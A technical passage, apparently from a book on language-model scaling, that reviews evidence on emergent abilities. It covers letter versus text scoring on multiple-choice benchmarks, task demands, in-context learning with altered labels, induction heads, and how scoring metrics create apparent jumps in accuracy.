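In multiple-choice tests, the classifier can compare the probabilities the model gives to either the options' letters or their full text. To answer with a letter, the model has to identify the right option, connect it with its letter, and give that letter the highest probability. With full text, the classifier scores each option separately as a continuation of the question, so the model needs no letters and does not see the other options.

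*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, compared the two formats on 15 causal models and ten tasks. The models had only been pretrained, and each prompt contained five solved examples. The table shows accuracy for ten of the models on ARC-Easy and MMLU, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | ARC-Easy, letter | ARC-Easy, text | MMLU, letter | MMLU, text |
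|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.0 | 63.4 | 26.5 | 31.1 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 24.3 | 69.5 | 26.2 | 33.6 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 69.6 | 75.3 | 40.4 | 37.1 |
| Pythia-6.7B | 24.9 | 72.6 | 25.4 | 37.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.3 | 80.6 | 28.0 | 42.1 |
| OLMo-7B | 27.0 | 78.9 | 28.3 | 40.5 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 54.4 | 42.4 |
| Llama2-7B | 70.6 | 84.0 | 46.2 | 44.4 |
| Llama2-13B | 85.0 | 85.9 | 55.8 | 47.6 |
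| Llama3-70B | 97.7 | 89.6 | 79.8 | 60.7 |

Falcon-7B answers 81% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly by text and 25% by letter. OLMo-7B-0424 is a later version of OLMo-7B with the same number of parameters and better training data. It scores 57 points higher than OLMo-7B by letter but only 3 points higher by text. Most of the 57-point gain therefore comes from a better ability to answer by letter rather than from more science knowledge.

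With option text, all 15 models are above chance on both tests, so any threshold lies below 1 billion parameters. With letters, there is no single threshold, because StableLM2 is well above chance at 1.6 billion parameters while five models of about 7 billion are not. Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, scores 45.3% on MMLU by letter in a longer list of results in the same paper.

The two Pythia models share their training data. From 1 to 6.7 billion parameters, their MMLU accuracy rises by 6.6 points when they answer with the text of an option, but stays at chance when they answer with its letter. The rise is 2.4 points per doubling in size, close to UnifiedQA's. The first MMLU experiment tested GPT-3 with letters only, so GPT-3's accuracy by text probably also rose slowly over the sizes where its measured accuracy was flat.

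The other tasks confirm that the letter threshold comes from the answer format. On seven of them (two sets of science questions, OpenBookQA, MMLU, HellaSwag and two tests of common sense), the same eight models score within 5 points of chance when they answer by letter, and the other seven models all score at least 15 points above chance. A single skill that all seven tests require explains this pattern much better than a separate threshold for each kind of knowledge, because separate thresholds would lead some models to pass one test and fail another.

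The skill can also appear in the middle of training. Gu and colleagues followed OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU and found that its accuracy when answering by letter was at chance until about 400 billion tokens, then rose and overtook its accuracy when answering by text. The text accuracy was above chance from early on and levelled off later.

How models connect letters with options is less clear. Weak models often favour one letter, such as B, whatever the question. This is label bias again, and it gives a score near chance when the right answers are evenly spread over the letters. *Calibration in Deep Learning* cites later work that also attributes models' uneven choices in multiple-choice tests to a preference for particular letter tokens. But removing a constant preference would help only if the model also connected the right option with its letter. Small models can learn this connection through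 fine-tuning, as Qwen3-0.6B did when Sood and Savelka trained it to answer by letter.

Scoring by option text is a poor measure of strong models. Llama3-70B scores 93.7% by letter and 69.0% by text on the harder science questions, because a model that sees one option at a time cannot compare it with the others or deal with "none of the above". Gu and colleagues therefore test every model both ways and keep the better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later OLMo family, follows the same rule, and *Models Know Models Best* (2026) tests 22 models in both formats. Keeping the better score removes the artificial flat stretch in the curve for small models. However, points on one curve can then come from two different tests, so a bend where the format changes should be checked in each format's scores separately.

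A score above chance does not prove knowledge either. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) gave 12 models the options without the question, and the models often still scored above chance. They then built 820 questions in pairs, with the same two options but opposite answers, so that the options alone could not reveal the answer. The models' ranking stayed nearly the same (a rank correlation of about 0.9). The options can therefore help a model score above chance, but they do not seem to determine which models do best.

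### Task demands

Children may also fail a test because they misunderstand the question or forget part of it. Developmental psychologists call such difficulties task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether task demands hurt small language models more than large ones.

They tested 13 causal models from five families without fine-tuning: Pythia (five sizes from 1 to 12 billion parameters), OLMo (1 and 7 billion), Gemma (2 and 7 billion), Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). For each of four abilities, they compared a low-demand test with a high-demand one. The low-demand test either had the model choose among given answers instead of writing one freely, or measured the probability of a word or sentence instead of asking the model a question about it. The last column shows whether the gap between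 the two tests depended on model size.

| Ability | Low demands | High demands | Effect of size on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies between rows of digits | choose among given answers | write the missing digits | z = 2.63, p = 0.009 |
| Resisting an intuitive wrong answer | choose between the right and the intuitive answer | write the answer | not significant |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | probability of the word after the passage | probability of the word after a question asking for it | t = 7.65, p = 0.005 |
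| Recognizing grammatical sentences | compare the probabilities of two sentences | ask which sentence is more correct | z = 2.00, p = 0.046 |

Except in word prediction, they measure the gap in log odds:

gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(a′ / (1 − a′)),

where a is the accuracy with low demands and a′ the accuracy with high demands. Accuracies of 60% and 20%, for example, give a gap of 1.8, and accuracies of 90% and 80% give a gap of 0.8. For word prediction, the gap is the difference between the two log-probabilities of the correct word.

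In all four cases the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. It also shrank during training. Hu and Frank tested OLMo 7B at ten points in training on analogies and word prediction, and progress appeared earlier on the low-demand tests (z = 2.64, p = 0.008 for analogies; t = 24.41, p < 0.0001 for words).

The four results are not equally convincing. Two of the tests compare choosing an answer from a list with writing it. A model without the ability being tested can still choose the right answer by luck but will almost never write it by luck, so some of the gap in small models may reflect chance rather than hidden ability. The formula gives an infinite gap when a model never writes a correct answer, as happened with Pythia 1B in the test of intuitive answers.

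On that test, the gap between choosing an answer and writing one can also shrink because larger models get worse at choosing, even if they get no better at writing. In one question, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the intuitive answer is $3. Larger models assigned a much higher probability to $3 than to $1.50. Small models assigned a slightly higher probability to $1.50 than to $3, but a much higher one to other answers.

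Word prediction and grammar avoid the guessing problem. In word prediction, both tests measure the probability of the same word, so luck doesn't affect the result. In grammar, guessing scores 50% on both tests. The grammar result is only just significant, though, and does not hold in every model family. The Pythia and OLMo models stayed near 50% when asked about the sentences, and their gaps hardly changed with size. Pythia's gap also hardly changed with size in the tests that compared choosing with writing. Hu and Frank suspect this is because Pythia was trained on about a tenth as much text as the others. They used only one wording for each question about a word or sentence, so another wording might give a different gap.

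It is not always obvious in advance which tests are demanding. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested a model on the same facts in several ways during training. The model could complete sentences with the facts after 70,000 training steps and answer open questions after 85,000, but multiple-choice questions took 99,000 steps and negated ones 868,000. It could check whether a statement was true only later still. The model could therefore produce an answer before it could choose one, the reverse of what Hu and Frank assumed. However, Hu and Frank's models never saw the list of options, because the classifier only compared the probabilities of the answers. A multiple-choice question in the prompt requires the model to read the options and follow the format.

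### Whether the format is part of the ability

Handling a format is arguably part of the ability. Knowing that Falcon-7B would do well if its answers were read differently doesn't help someone who needs a model to answer by letter. Much of the usefulness of large models also comes from understanding questions and following instructions, so a test that doesn't require these skills may leave out something worth measuring.

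This is right for somebody choosing a model to use with a fixed prompt, but it does not support the claim that knowledge of science, law or history appears suddenly at some size. If a model answers most science questions correctly by text but guesses by letter, it lacks the ability to answer by letter, and researchers should describe the missing ability that way. Seven tests on which models start to beat chance at the same size are evidence of one new skill rather than seven.

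A better objection is that the less demanding tests may overstate what models know. Holtzman and colleagues point out that a program can solve the ARC-Easy questions just by looking for words that often occur together. A model's high score by option text could partly reflect such associations, while answering by letter might require a firmer grasp of the answer. Results on MMLU, a harder test, partly fit this objection, since small models score only 6 to 17 points above chance by text. But if answering by letter only required better knowledge, the models with the best scores by text should be the first to succeed at it. StableLM2-1.6B scores 5 points lower than Falcon-7B by text on both ARC-Easy and MMLU, yet it can answer by letter and Falcon-7B can't.

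## Learning the task from examples in the prompt

Gu and colleagues put five solved examples in every prompt, but Falcon-7B still did no better than guessing when it had to answer with a letter. What a model gets from such examples depends only partly on its size.

Examples can show a model which task it faces, so that it applies what it learned in pretraining. A model that sees film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" may recognise sentiment classification, even if some of the labels are wrong. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition. Examples can also teach a rule, by showing which texts get which label. Pan and colleagues call this task learning. If a model only recognises the task, then

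p(y | x, the pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K)) = p(y | x, the texts x₁, …, x_K, the labels y₁, …, y_K),

so shuffling the labels among the examples would not change its predictions. Researchers separate the two abilities by changing the labels in the examples and leaving the texts alone:

| Labels in the examples | Label for "No reason to watch it." | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | negative | recognition or learning |
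| Random | positive or negative, by lot | recognition |
| Meaningless | foo | learning |
| Flipped | positive | learning that outweighs the meaning of the label word |

### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 16 solved examples to six causal models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered the scores of nearly all models by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text. Min and colleagues conclude that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels,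 the kind of text and the format.

Part of this result arises because wrong labels can't hurt a model that is already guessing. In the ordinary set-up, three of the models, with 774 million, 6 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, did not clearly beat guessing on many of the classification datasets. The pairing of inputs and labels also mattered more in some cases than on average. When every label was wrong, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification.

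Pan and colleagues repeated the test on 16 classification datasets with three families of causal models: GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), OPT (350 million to 66 billion) and LLaMA (7 to 65 billion). With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. With eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points and the smallest OPT model by about 5. With correct labels, larger models were more accurate, so the gap in accuracy between correct and random labels grew with model size.

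Task recognition therefore does not seem to have a threshold in this range. However, the flat curve may understate how well large models recognise tasks. A model that learns from examples also learns from wrong ones, so random labels can mislead a large model but not a small model that ignores the labels.

### Meaningless labels

To test learning, Pan and colleagues replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed all wording that described the task. They randomly reassigned these replacements for every prompt, because models associated even "0" with "negative". Small models scored about the same regardless of how many examples they saw. Among larger models, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate as they were with the correct labels, but LLaMA-65B was not. Accuracy rose more steeply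 with size on sentiment classification than on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, used "foo" and "bar" as labels. Their cleanest comparison is between three PaLM models that differ only in size, each given 8 examples per class. On RTE, the models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored around chance and the one with 540 billion scored well above it. On ETHOS, a hate-speech dataset, the jump came between 8 and 62 billion. On film reviews and three other tasks, even small models could do better than guessing. But with only 100 test questions per dataset, a model that guesses will often score anywhere from 40% to 60%, so a slow improvement on RTE could have gone unnoticed.

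A model that succeeds with "foo" and "bar" as labels may have recognised that the reviews differ in sentiment and learned only that "foo" stands for the bad ones, rather than learning a new task. Pan and colleagues accept that what they call task learning could be an advanced form of recognition. Linking a familiar class to an arbitrary name is much like linking an answer option to its letter, which many models of around 7 billion parameters could not do.

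A rule with no counterpart in ordinary text is a stricter test. Jerry Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex models, which were trained on code, on lists of 16 numbers that a hidden linear rule sorted into two groups. The largest model beat guessing by 19 points. None of the smaller models beat guessing by more than 9 points, a margin that could be due to chance on 100 questions. OpenAI did not publish the sizes of these models, so we can't tell from this result how large a model must be to learn such a rule.

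### Flipped labels

Flipping the labels in the examples makes them contradict what the label words mean. The test questions keep their true labels, so a model that follows the examples scores below 50% on a two-class task. In the same study, text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, averaged 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with flipped ones. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. PaLM models went as low as 31%, while GPT-3 models of every size fell only to about chance. Jerry Wei and colleagues call the ability to override a label's meaning emergent, and they class even the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters as small.

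Pan and colleagues found that this same model could learn meaningless labels. The results are compatible, because a label like "foo" has no relevant meaning for the model to override. Jerry Wei and colleagues compared the two tests directly and found that models nearly always did better with meaningless labels than with flipped ones.

Some of the abruptness comes from the test itself. The model's scores depend on both the meaning of the label words and the examples in the prompt, and the model follows whichever has more weight. When the two weights are close, a small increase in the weight of the examples moves accuracy from above 50% to below it, even if that weight grows steadily with model size. Adding examples with flipped labels should also increase their weight, and so lower accuracy within a single model.

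The data for this check come from *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), which covers eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives their accuracy on SST-2. One model is marked "base". The others either had extra training on instructions or lack a label showing whether they did.

| Model | 8 correct examples | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
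|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 84.2 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 90.7 | 76.1 | 71.7 | 68.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 90.7 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Mistral, 7B | 91.8 | 87.3 | 87.0 | 80.7 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 94.0 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B (base) | 91.9 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 92.5 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 93.1 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

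Accuracy falls in every model between four and eight flipped examples, with no sign of levelling off. The base version of Llama 3.1 follows the flipped labels more often than not, and its accuracy on ETHOS fell to 34.6%, from 75.2% with correct labels. Size explains little in this range, since the Gemma models with 1 and 12 billion parameters end up only 4 points apart and the one with 4 billion is affected least by the flipped labels.

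The "semantic override rate" that Krishna Kumar reports was exactly zero throughout, but any model would score zero, including one that flipped its answers perfectly. The rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the flipped one, and the two always differ. It therefore doesn't support Kumar's conclusion that few-shot prompts cannot override label meanings in models of this size. The accuracies support a weaker conclusion, that eight examples are too few for most of these models. Jerry Wei and colleagues used 32 in their tests with flipped labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models also usually did significantly worse with flipped labels on tasks where they could beat guessing with correct ones. Min and colleagues' finding that labels hardly matter does not hold for these models.

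### Induction heads

Researchers can observe part of the mechanism that lets a model use examples in its prompt. Attention heads, which are unrelated to classification heads, move information between tokens. For each token, an attention head in a causal model assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then gathers information from each in proportion to its weight. These weights make up the head's attention pattern.

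An induction head finds an earlier match for the current token and copies whatever followed it. Take the string "red fox blue owl red". The mechanism predicts "fox" as follows:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for "fox" now carries the information "comes after red".
2. At the final "red", the induction head looks for a vector with that information and puts most of its weight on "fox".
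3. It raises the score of "fox" as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in pretraining. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies these heads by testing whether they use the rule to continue repeated sequences of random tokens.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 causal models through training and measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference shows how much a model gains from additional context. It rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A reduction of 0.4 in loss makes the right token about 1.5 times as probable (e^0.4). Induction heads formed in the same short period. Models with one layer never developed them and gained little from context,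 because an induction head relies on vectors prepared by a head in an earlier layer.

The timing alone could be a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to let a head match on the preceding token within a single layer. One-layer models then showed the same improvement. When they removed induction heads from small trained models, the models lost much of their gain from context. For large models, their evidence is limited to correlations and a few examples. Work on simplified tasks supports their account. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found three smaller circuits whose interaction produces the abrupt change. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the formation of an induction head drives the drop in loss.

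Models with more than one layer gained about the same amount from context at every size. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) likewise describes induction heads as forming very early in pretraining regardless of model size, as long as the model has two layers and several heads per layer. Simple copying is therefore a poor explanation for thresholds at billions of parameters.

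Classification needs a looser match than exact copying, because a new review rarely repeats an old one. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that makes such looser matches and also passes the test for exact copying. They labelled a month with an animal 0, a month with a fruit 1, a colour with an animal 2 and a colour with a fruit 3. At "July lion", the head attended mostly to earlier months with animals, and it put about 65% of its attention on examples of the right category. This amounts to learning meaningless labels, though one hand-picked head does not show how much such heads contribute in general.

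Later work suggests that recognising a task and learning it depend on different attention heads. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the heads most important for recognition attend to the examples' labels, while those most important for learning attend to the new question. Induction heads helped mainly with recognising the set of possible labels, and much less with picking the correct one. The two abilities may also interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that they compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse few-shot results. The team also adaptively combined two small models, which together outperformed a model with more than twice the parameters.

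### The Pythia study

Olsson and colleagues trained each model once. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ten training runs with different seeds for each of five sizes of Pythia (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). In one task, the input gives a string of digits, then repeats it without the last digit. A model succeeds if it ranks the missing digit above every other token.

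At the smaller sizes, some runs learned the task and others never did. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million parameters, and all ten at 410 million. (This does not prove that every run at those sizes would succeed. If the true success rate were 74%, ten out of ten would still succeed about once in 20 tries.) Larger models also learned the task earlier on average. A researcher with only one run per size could place the threshold at different sizes depending on the seeds.

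Within a run, the probability of the right digit stayed very low and then jumped between two checkpoints, or saved copies of the model. Baherwani and colleagues ran the checkpoint just before the first successful one with its own weights, but forced some of its heads to use the later checkpoint's attention patterns. Doing this for the 16 most helpful heads recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. Those heads included one that attends to the previous token and one that finds the digit to copy, which are the two parts of an induction mechanism.

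This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in time, because only the attention patterns changed. However, it applies to only one moment in training. The two checkpoints are adjacent, so everything else the task requires was probably already in place.

Different inputs for the same task became solvable at different times, so accuracy over a whole test can rise gradually even when the model abruptly becomes able to answer each question. In the models with 410 million parameters, the sets of 16 heads for two inputs overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for random sets.

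### Synthetic tasks and their limits

Baherwani and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data to find out what makes an attention pattern hard to learn. In one task, the input is a row of 16 bits, and each output bit says whether the number of ones among three particular input bits is odd. The network has to discover which three bits matter for each output. Its loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped suddenly whenever it found the right positions for another output bit. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the correct positions from the start, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once, which showed that the difficulty was in finding the positions rather than in the arithmetic.

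Longer inputs made the search much harder. The network could learn any version of the task with 8 input bits, but with 32 it almost always failed to learn it within 10,000 training steps. The exceptions were the simplest cases, where an output bit depended on one input bit or on all of them. In another task, each cell of a row depended on three neighbouring cells of the previous row. Networks learned this with short rows but made no progress with rows of 512 cells unless they had the same help with attention.

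More attention heads improved learning in both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately, so having more heads makes it more likely that one succeeds. If every head had an independent 5% chance, at least one of 8 heads would succeed 34% of the time, and at least one of 32 heads 81% of the time. Learning could then be abrupt in a single run while the share of runs that succeed rises gradually with size. But adding parameters did not always help. On the task with bits, adding layers made the network worse, and networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it at all.

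These tasks differ considerably from text classification. The right positions are fixed in the artificial data, but in a prompt they depend on the content of the text. Baherwani and colleagues add that their Pythia models all have fewer than a billion parameters and that the abilities they tested are elementary. Results for larger Pythia models show that a model able to copy can still lack a great deal. All ten runs with 160 million parameters could repeat a string, yet Gu and colleagues found that Pythia-6.7B, about 40 times as large, scored at chance on MMLU when it answered by letter.

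Answering by letter may require another attention pattern that links the correct option to its letter. That would fit the rise midway through OLMo's training, but it remains a guess until someone transplants attention patterns between checkpoints on a test answered by letter.

### Whether emergent abilities are in-context learning

In 2023, Lu and colleagues argued that most reported emergent abilities are in-context learning, the use of examples in a prompt. They tested 18 models on 22 tasks. When models had neither solved examples nor instruction training, only 2 of 14 tasks previously counted as emergent still showed a jump in performance. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, defend a version of this view in which models extrapolate from their training data and the examples direct them to the relevant part of it. For instance, a model given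 "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" answers 12 because both examples add an extra 1 to the sum.

Models with instruction training also solve tasks without examples, which looks like a problem for this account. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) gave 90 models instruction training and found that their results correlate significantly with those of their base versions when the base versions are given examples. We would expect this if instructions and examples draw on the same abilities. But a correlation would be likely even if they worked differently, because both versions share the same pretraining and a hard task is hard for both.

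The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that also support a central role for in-context learning. Researchers abruptly switched a model's pretraining to a new language, and the model lost almost all of its in-context learning ability within 2,000 steps. This loss, rather than a failure to model the new language, kept later abilities from appearing.

The claim is weaker as an argument against emergence. Wei and colleagues defined their main cases as abilities to perform a task via few-shot prompting, so a test without examples in the prompt removes the condition under which they observed the jump. If the jump then disappears, it may have come from the use of examples rather than from knowledge of the task, but it still occurred. Models without instruction training also don't always need examples. The largest GPT-3 model beat guessing on MMLU without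 any, and even the smallest did so on HellaSwag. Lu and colleagues could reply that memory and knowledge of language are enough for such tests, and that their claim concerns tasks that require more.

"In-context learning" also covers too many different abilities to serve as a single explanation. Learning arbitrary labels depends on model size, but recognising a familiar task hardly does in Pan and colleagues' results, and neither does the gain from context that Olsson and colleagues measured. If one general skill at using examples lay behind all the jumps, they should come at about the same size within a model family, as they did on the seven tests that required answers by letter. In Wei and colleagues' catalogue they come at different sizes. Gopher, for example, beat chance on toxic comments at a much smaller size than on TruthfulQA. Some tasks may need a stronger version of the skill than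 others, but then in-context learning alone does not predict at what model size the next jump will come.

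## How the scoring rule shapes the curve

Jumps may also come from how researchers score a model's answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported jumps appear when models improve steadily but the scoring rule, or metric, distorts the improvement. Their argument is strongest for answers several tokens long, but most prompted classifiers answer with a single token.

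### Exact match

Suppose a model adds two numbers and the answer has five digits, with one token per digit. Exact match gives the answer 1 point if every digit is right and 0 otherwise. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, an answer of L tokens earns on average

exact match = p^L.

The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For L = 5:

| Probability of each digit being right | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
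|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 3% | 17% | 59% | 86% |
| Wrong digits per answer | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong digit and adds 14 points to exact match. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 also removes one wrong digit, but adds 42 points.

To bring in model size, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo assume that the loss on each token falls smoothly with the parameter count N, for instance as (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α negative. The probability of the right token is exp(−loss), so

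exact match = exp(−L · (N/c)^α).

The negative logarithm of exact match is therefore L times the loss. The score never jumps, but on a linear scale the score for a long answer stays near zero and then climbs steeply. The formula is approximate because, as the paper acknowledges, errors are not independent.

The team tested it on four GPT-3 models, which were given two solved examples and then had to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones. As model size increased, exact-match accuracy jumped for answers of four or five digits, while the number of edits needed to correct each of the same answers fell steadily. With more test questions, even the smallest model got some answers exactly right, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. As in the first MMLU experiment, though, the two largest models were far apart in size, so the shape of the curve between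 them is unknown.

For BIG-Bench, the team used a published "emergence score", which divides the range of a model family's results by the typical step between neighbouring sizes (the square root of the median squared step). Results of 25, 26, 25, 26 and 60 give a score of 35, while 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 give 4. At most 5 of 39 metrics showed signs of a jump. In a separate, hand-annotated list of jumps, over 92% occurred under exact match or multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 point if the right option has the highest probability.

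That 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two metrics. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo point out, however, that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, so jumps could have appeared under other metrics. They also warn that some jumps may be flukes. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which gives roughly 88,000 combinations, though they report about a million.

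The researchers then deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs improved steadily with size, but the share of photographs reconstructed with an error below a fixed cut-off jumped. Models that classify handwritten characters also improved steadily, but their scores jumped when the researchers gave credit only for getting every character in a sequence right. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. The researchers state that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities.

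### Answers of one token

A classifier that answers "positive" or "B" outputs one token (L = 1), so errors cannot multiply across tokens. They may not multiply much in longer labels either. Once a model has written the "not" in "not entailment", the remaining tokens are nearly certain, so the formula's assumption that errors are independent fails.

Multiple-choice grade still gives all-or-nothing credit, so the score on one question is a step function. But accuracy averages over many questions, and a model family may learn to answer them at different sizes, so accuracy can rise gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, defines such a score as the probability that a hidden continuous quantity exceeds a cut-off. With two classes, the hidden quantity can be the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

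In the earlier illustration of label bias, accuracy without bias was Φ(m), where m is the mean margin in standard deviations. Φ is steepest at m = 0, where accuracy is at chance. Raising m from 0 to 0.1 adds 4 points of accuracy, while raising it from 2 to 2.1 adds only half a point. Roughly the same holds for four options. If their scores vary independently, an advantage of 0.1 standard deviations for the right option raises accuracy from 25% to about 27.6%.

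Under these assumptions, a steady improvement in the margin raises accuracy from the start. All-or-nothing credit alone therefore can't produce a long flat stretch at chance. There must be another cause, such as a constant preference for one label or a margin that does not improve.

Average accuracy can also stay flat because larger models do worse on some questions and better on others. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped questions by difficulty. As models grew, accuracy on hard questions fell and later recovered, while accuracy on easy ones rose, dipped and then rose steadily. Among the smaller models, the two trends cancelled out. For example, if accuracy rises from 25% to 35% on half the questions and falls from 25% to 15% on the other half, overall accuracy stays at 25%.

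### The role of the wrong options

Schaeffer returned to multiple-choice tests a year later with a larger team. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, follow the calculation that leads from a model's raw output to its accuracy:

1. Take the log-probability of the right option, among everything the model could have written.
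2. Turn it into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, as in the label-word formula.
4. Give 1 point if the right option has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

They used five families of causal models and 12 benchmarks. For every question, they measured how closely each of these scores followed training compute within a family, using a rank correlation that equals 1 if more compute always means a higher score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between log-probability and compute exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Converting the log-probability to a probability didn't change the rank correlation, because the models stay in the same order. After the third step, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for only about 40% of questions, and accuracy followed compute even less closely. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

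The link weakens at the third step because the wrong options enter the calculation. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right answer to a four-option question. It is right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6. The probabilities of wrong options usually grow with compute too, but they can differ by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the right option.

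The raw probability of the correct answer can rise when a model has learned only the answer format. At first, the model might give each of the letters A to D a probability of 0.001. Once it has learned that a letter should come next, it might give each one 0.25. The correct letter is then 250 times as probable, but accuracy is still 25%. This weakens one piece of evidence against emergence, the finding by Wei and colleagues that the probability of the correct answer improved in small models while accuracy stayed close to random. Du and colleagues make the same objection to a 2023 study by Xia and colleagues, in which right and wrong options both became more probable during training and separated only near the end.

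Accuracy correlates less with compute partly because each answer is scored 0 or 1. Such a score cannot follow compute exactly, even if the model family gets a question wrong up to some size and right above it. If only the top tenth of the models get it right, the correlation is about 0.52. This does not explain the larger drop, from 90% to 40% of questions, because the share of probability is still a continuous score.

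These correlations are for single questions, whereas a benchmark score averages over thousands. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that fluctuations among the wrong options do not cancel out in the average, but they did not measure how much predictability the average loses. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published data on whole tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They found that task performance followed a straight line, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely alter the trend.

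### Flat stretches in continuous scores

If all-or-nothing scoring caused the flat stretches, they should disappear under a continuous score. The 2023 paper tested this on LaMDA, a family of Google models whose outputs were available through BIG-Bench. On the tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. This score takes the probability the model gives each option, squares its difference from the correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), and adds up the squares, so lower is better.

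Du and colleagues object that the Brier score can improve without any progress on the task. On a test where the four letters are equally often right, a model that is always certain of A scores 1.5. A model that gives every letter 25% gets a better score, 0.75, only because it is less confident, since neither has learned anything about the questions. A small model that strongly favors one letter could improve in the same way as it grows, so only scores below 0.75 are evidence of knowledge. Du and colleagues calculated the guessing level for each of the four LaMDA tasks and concluded that only the largest model did better than guessing. They had to assume that the published scores were divided by the number of options, which seems likely, since one of the smallest model's scores would otherwise be implausibly good.

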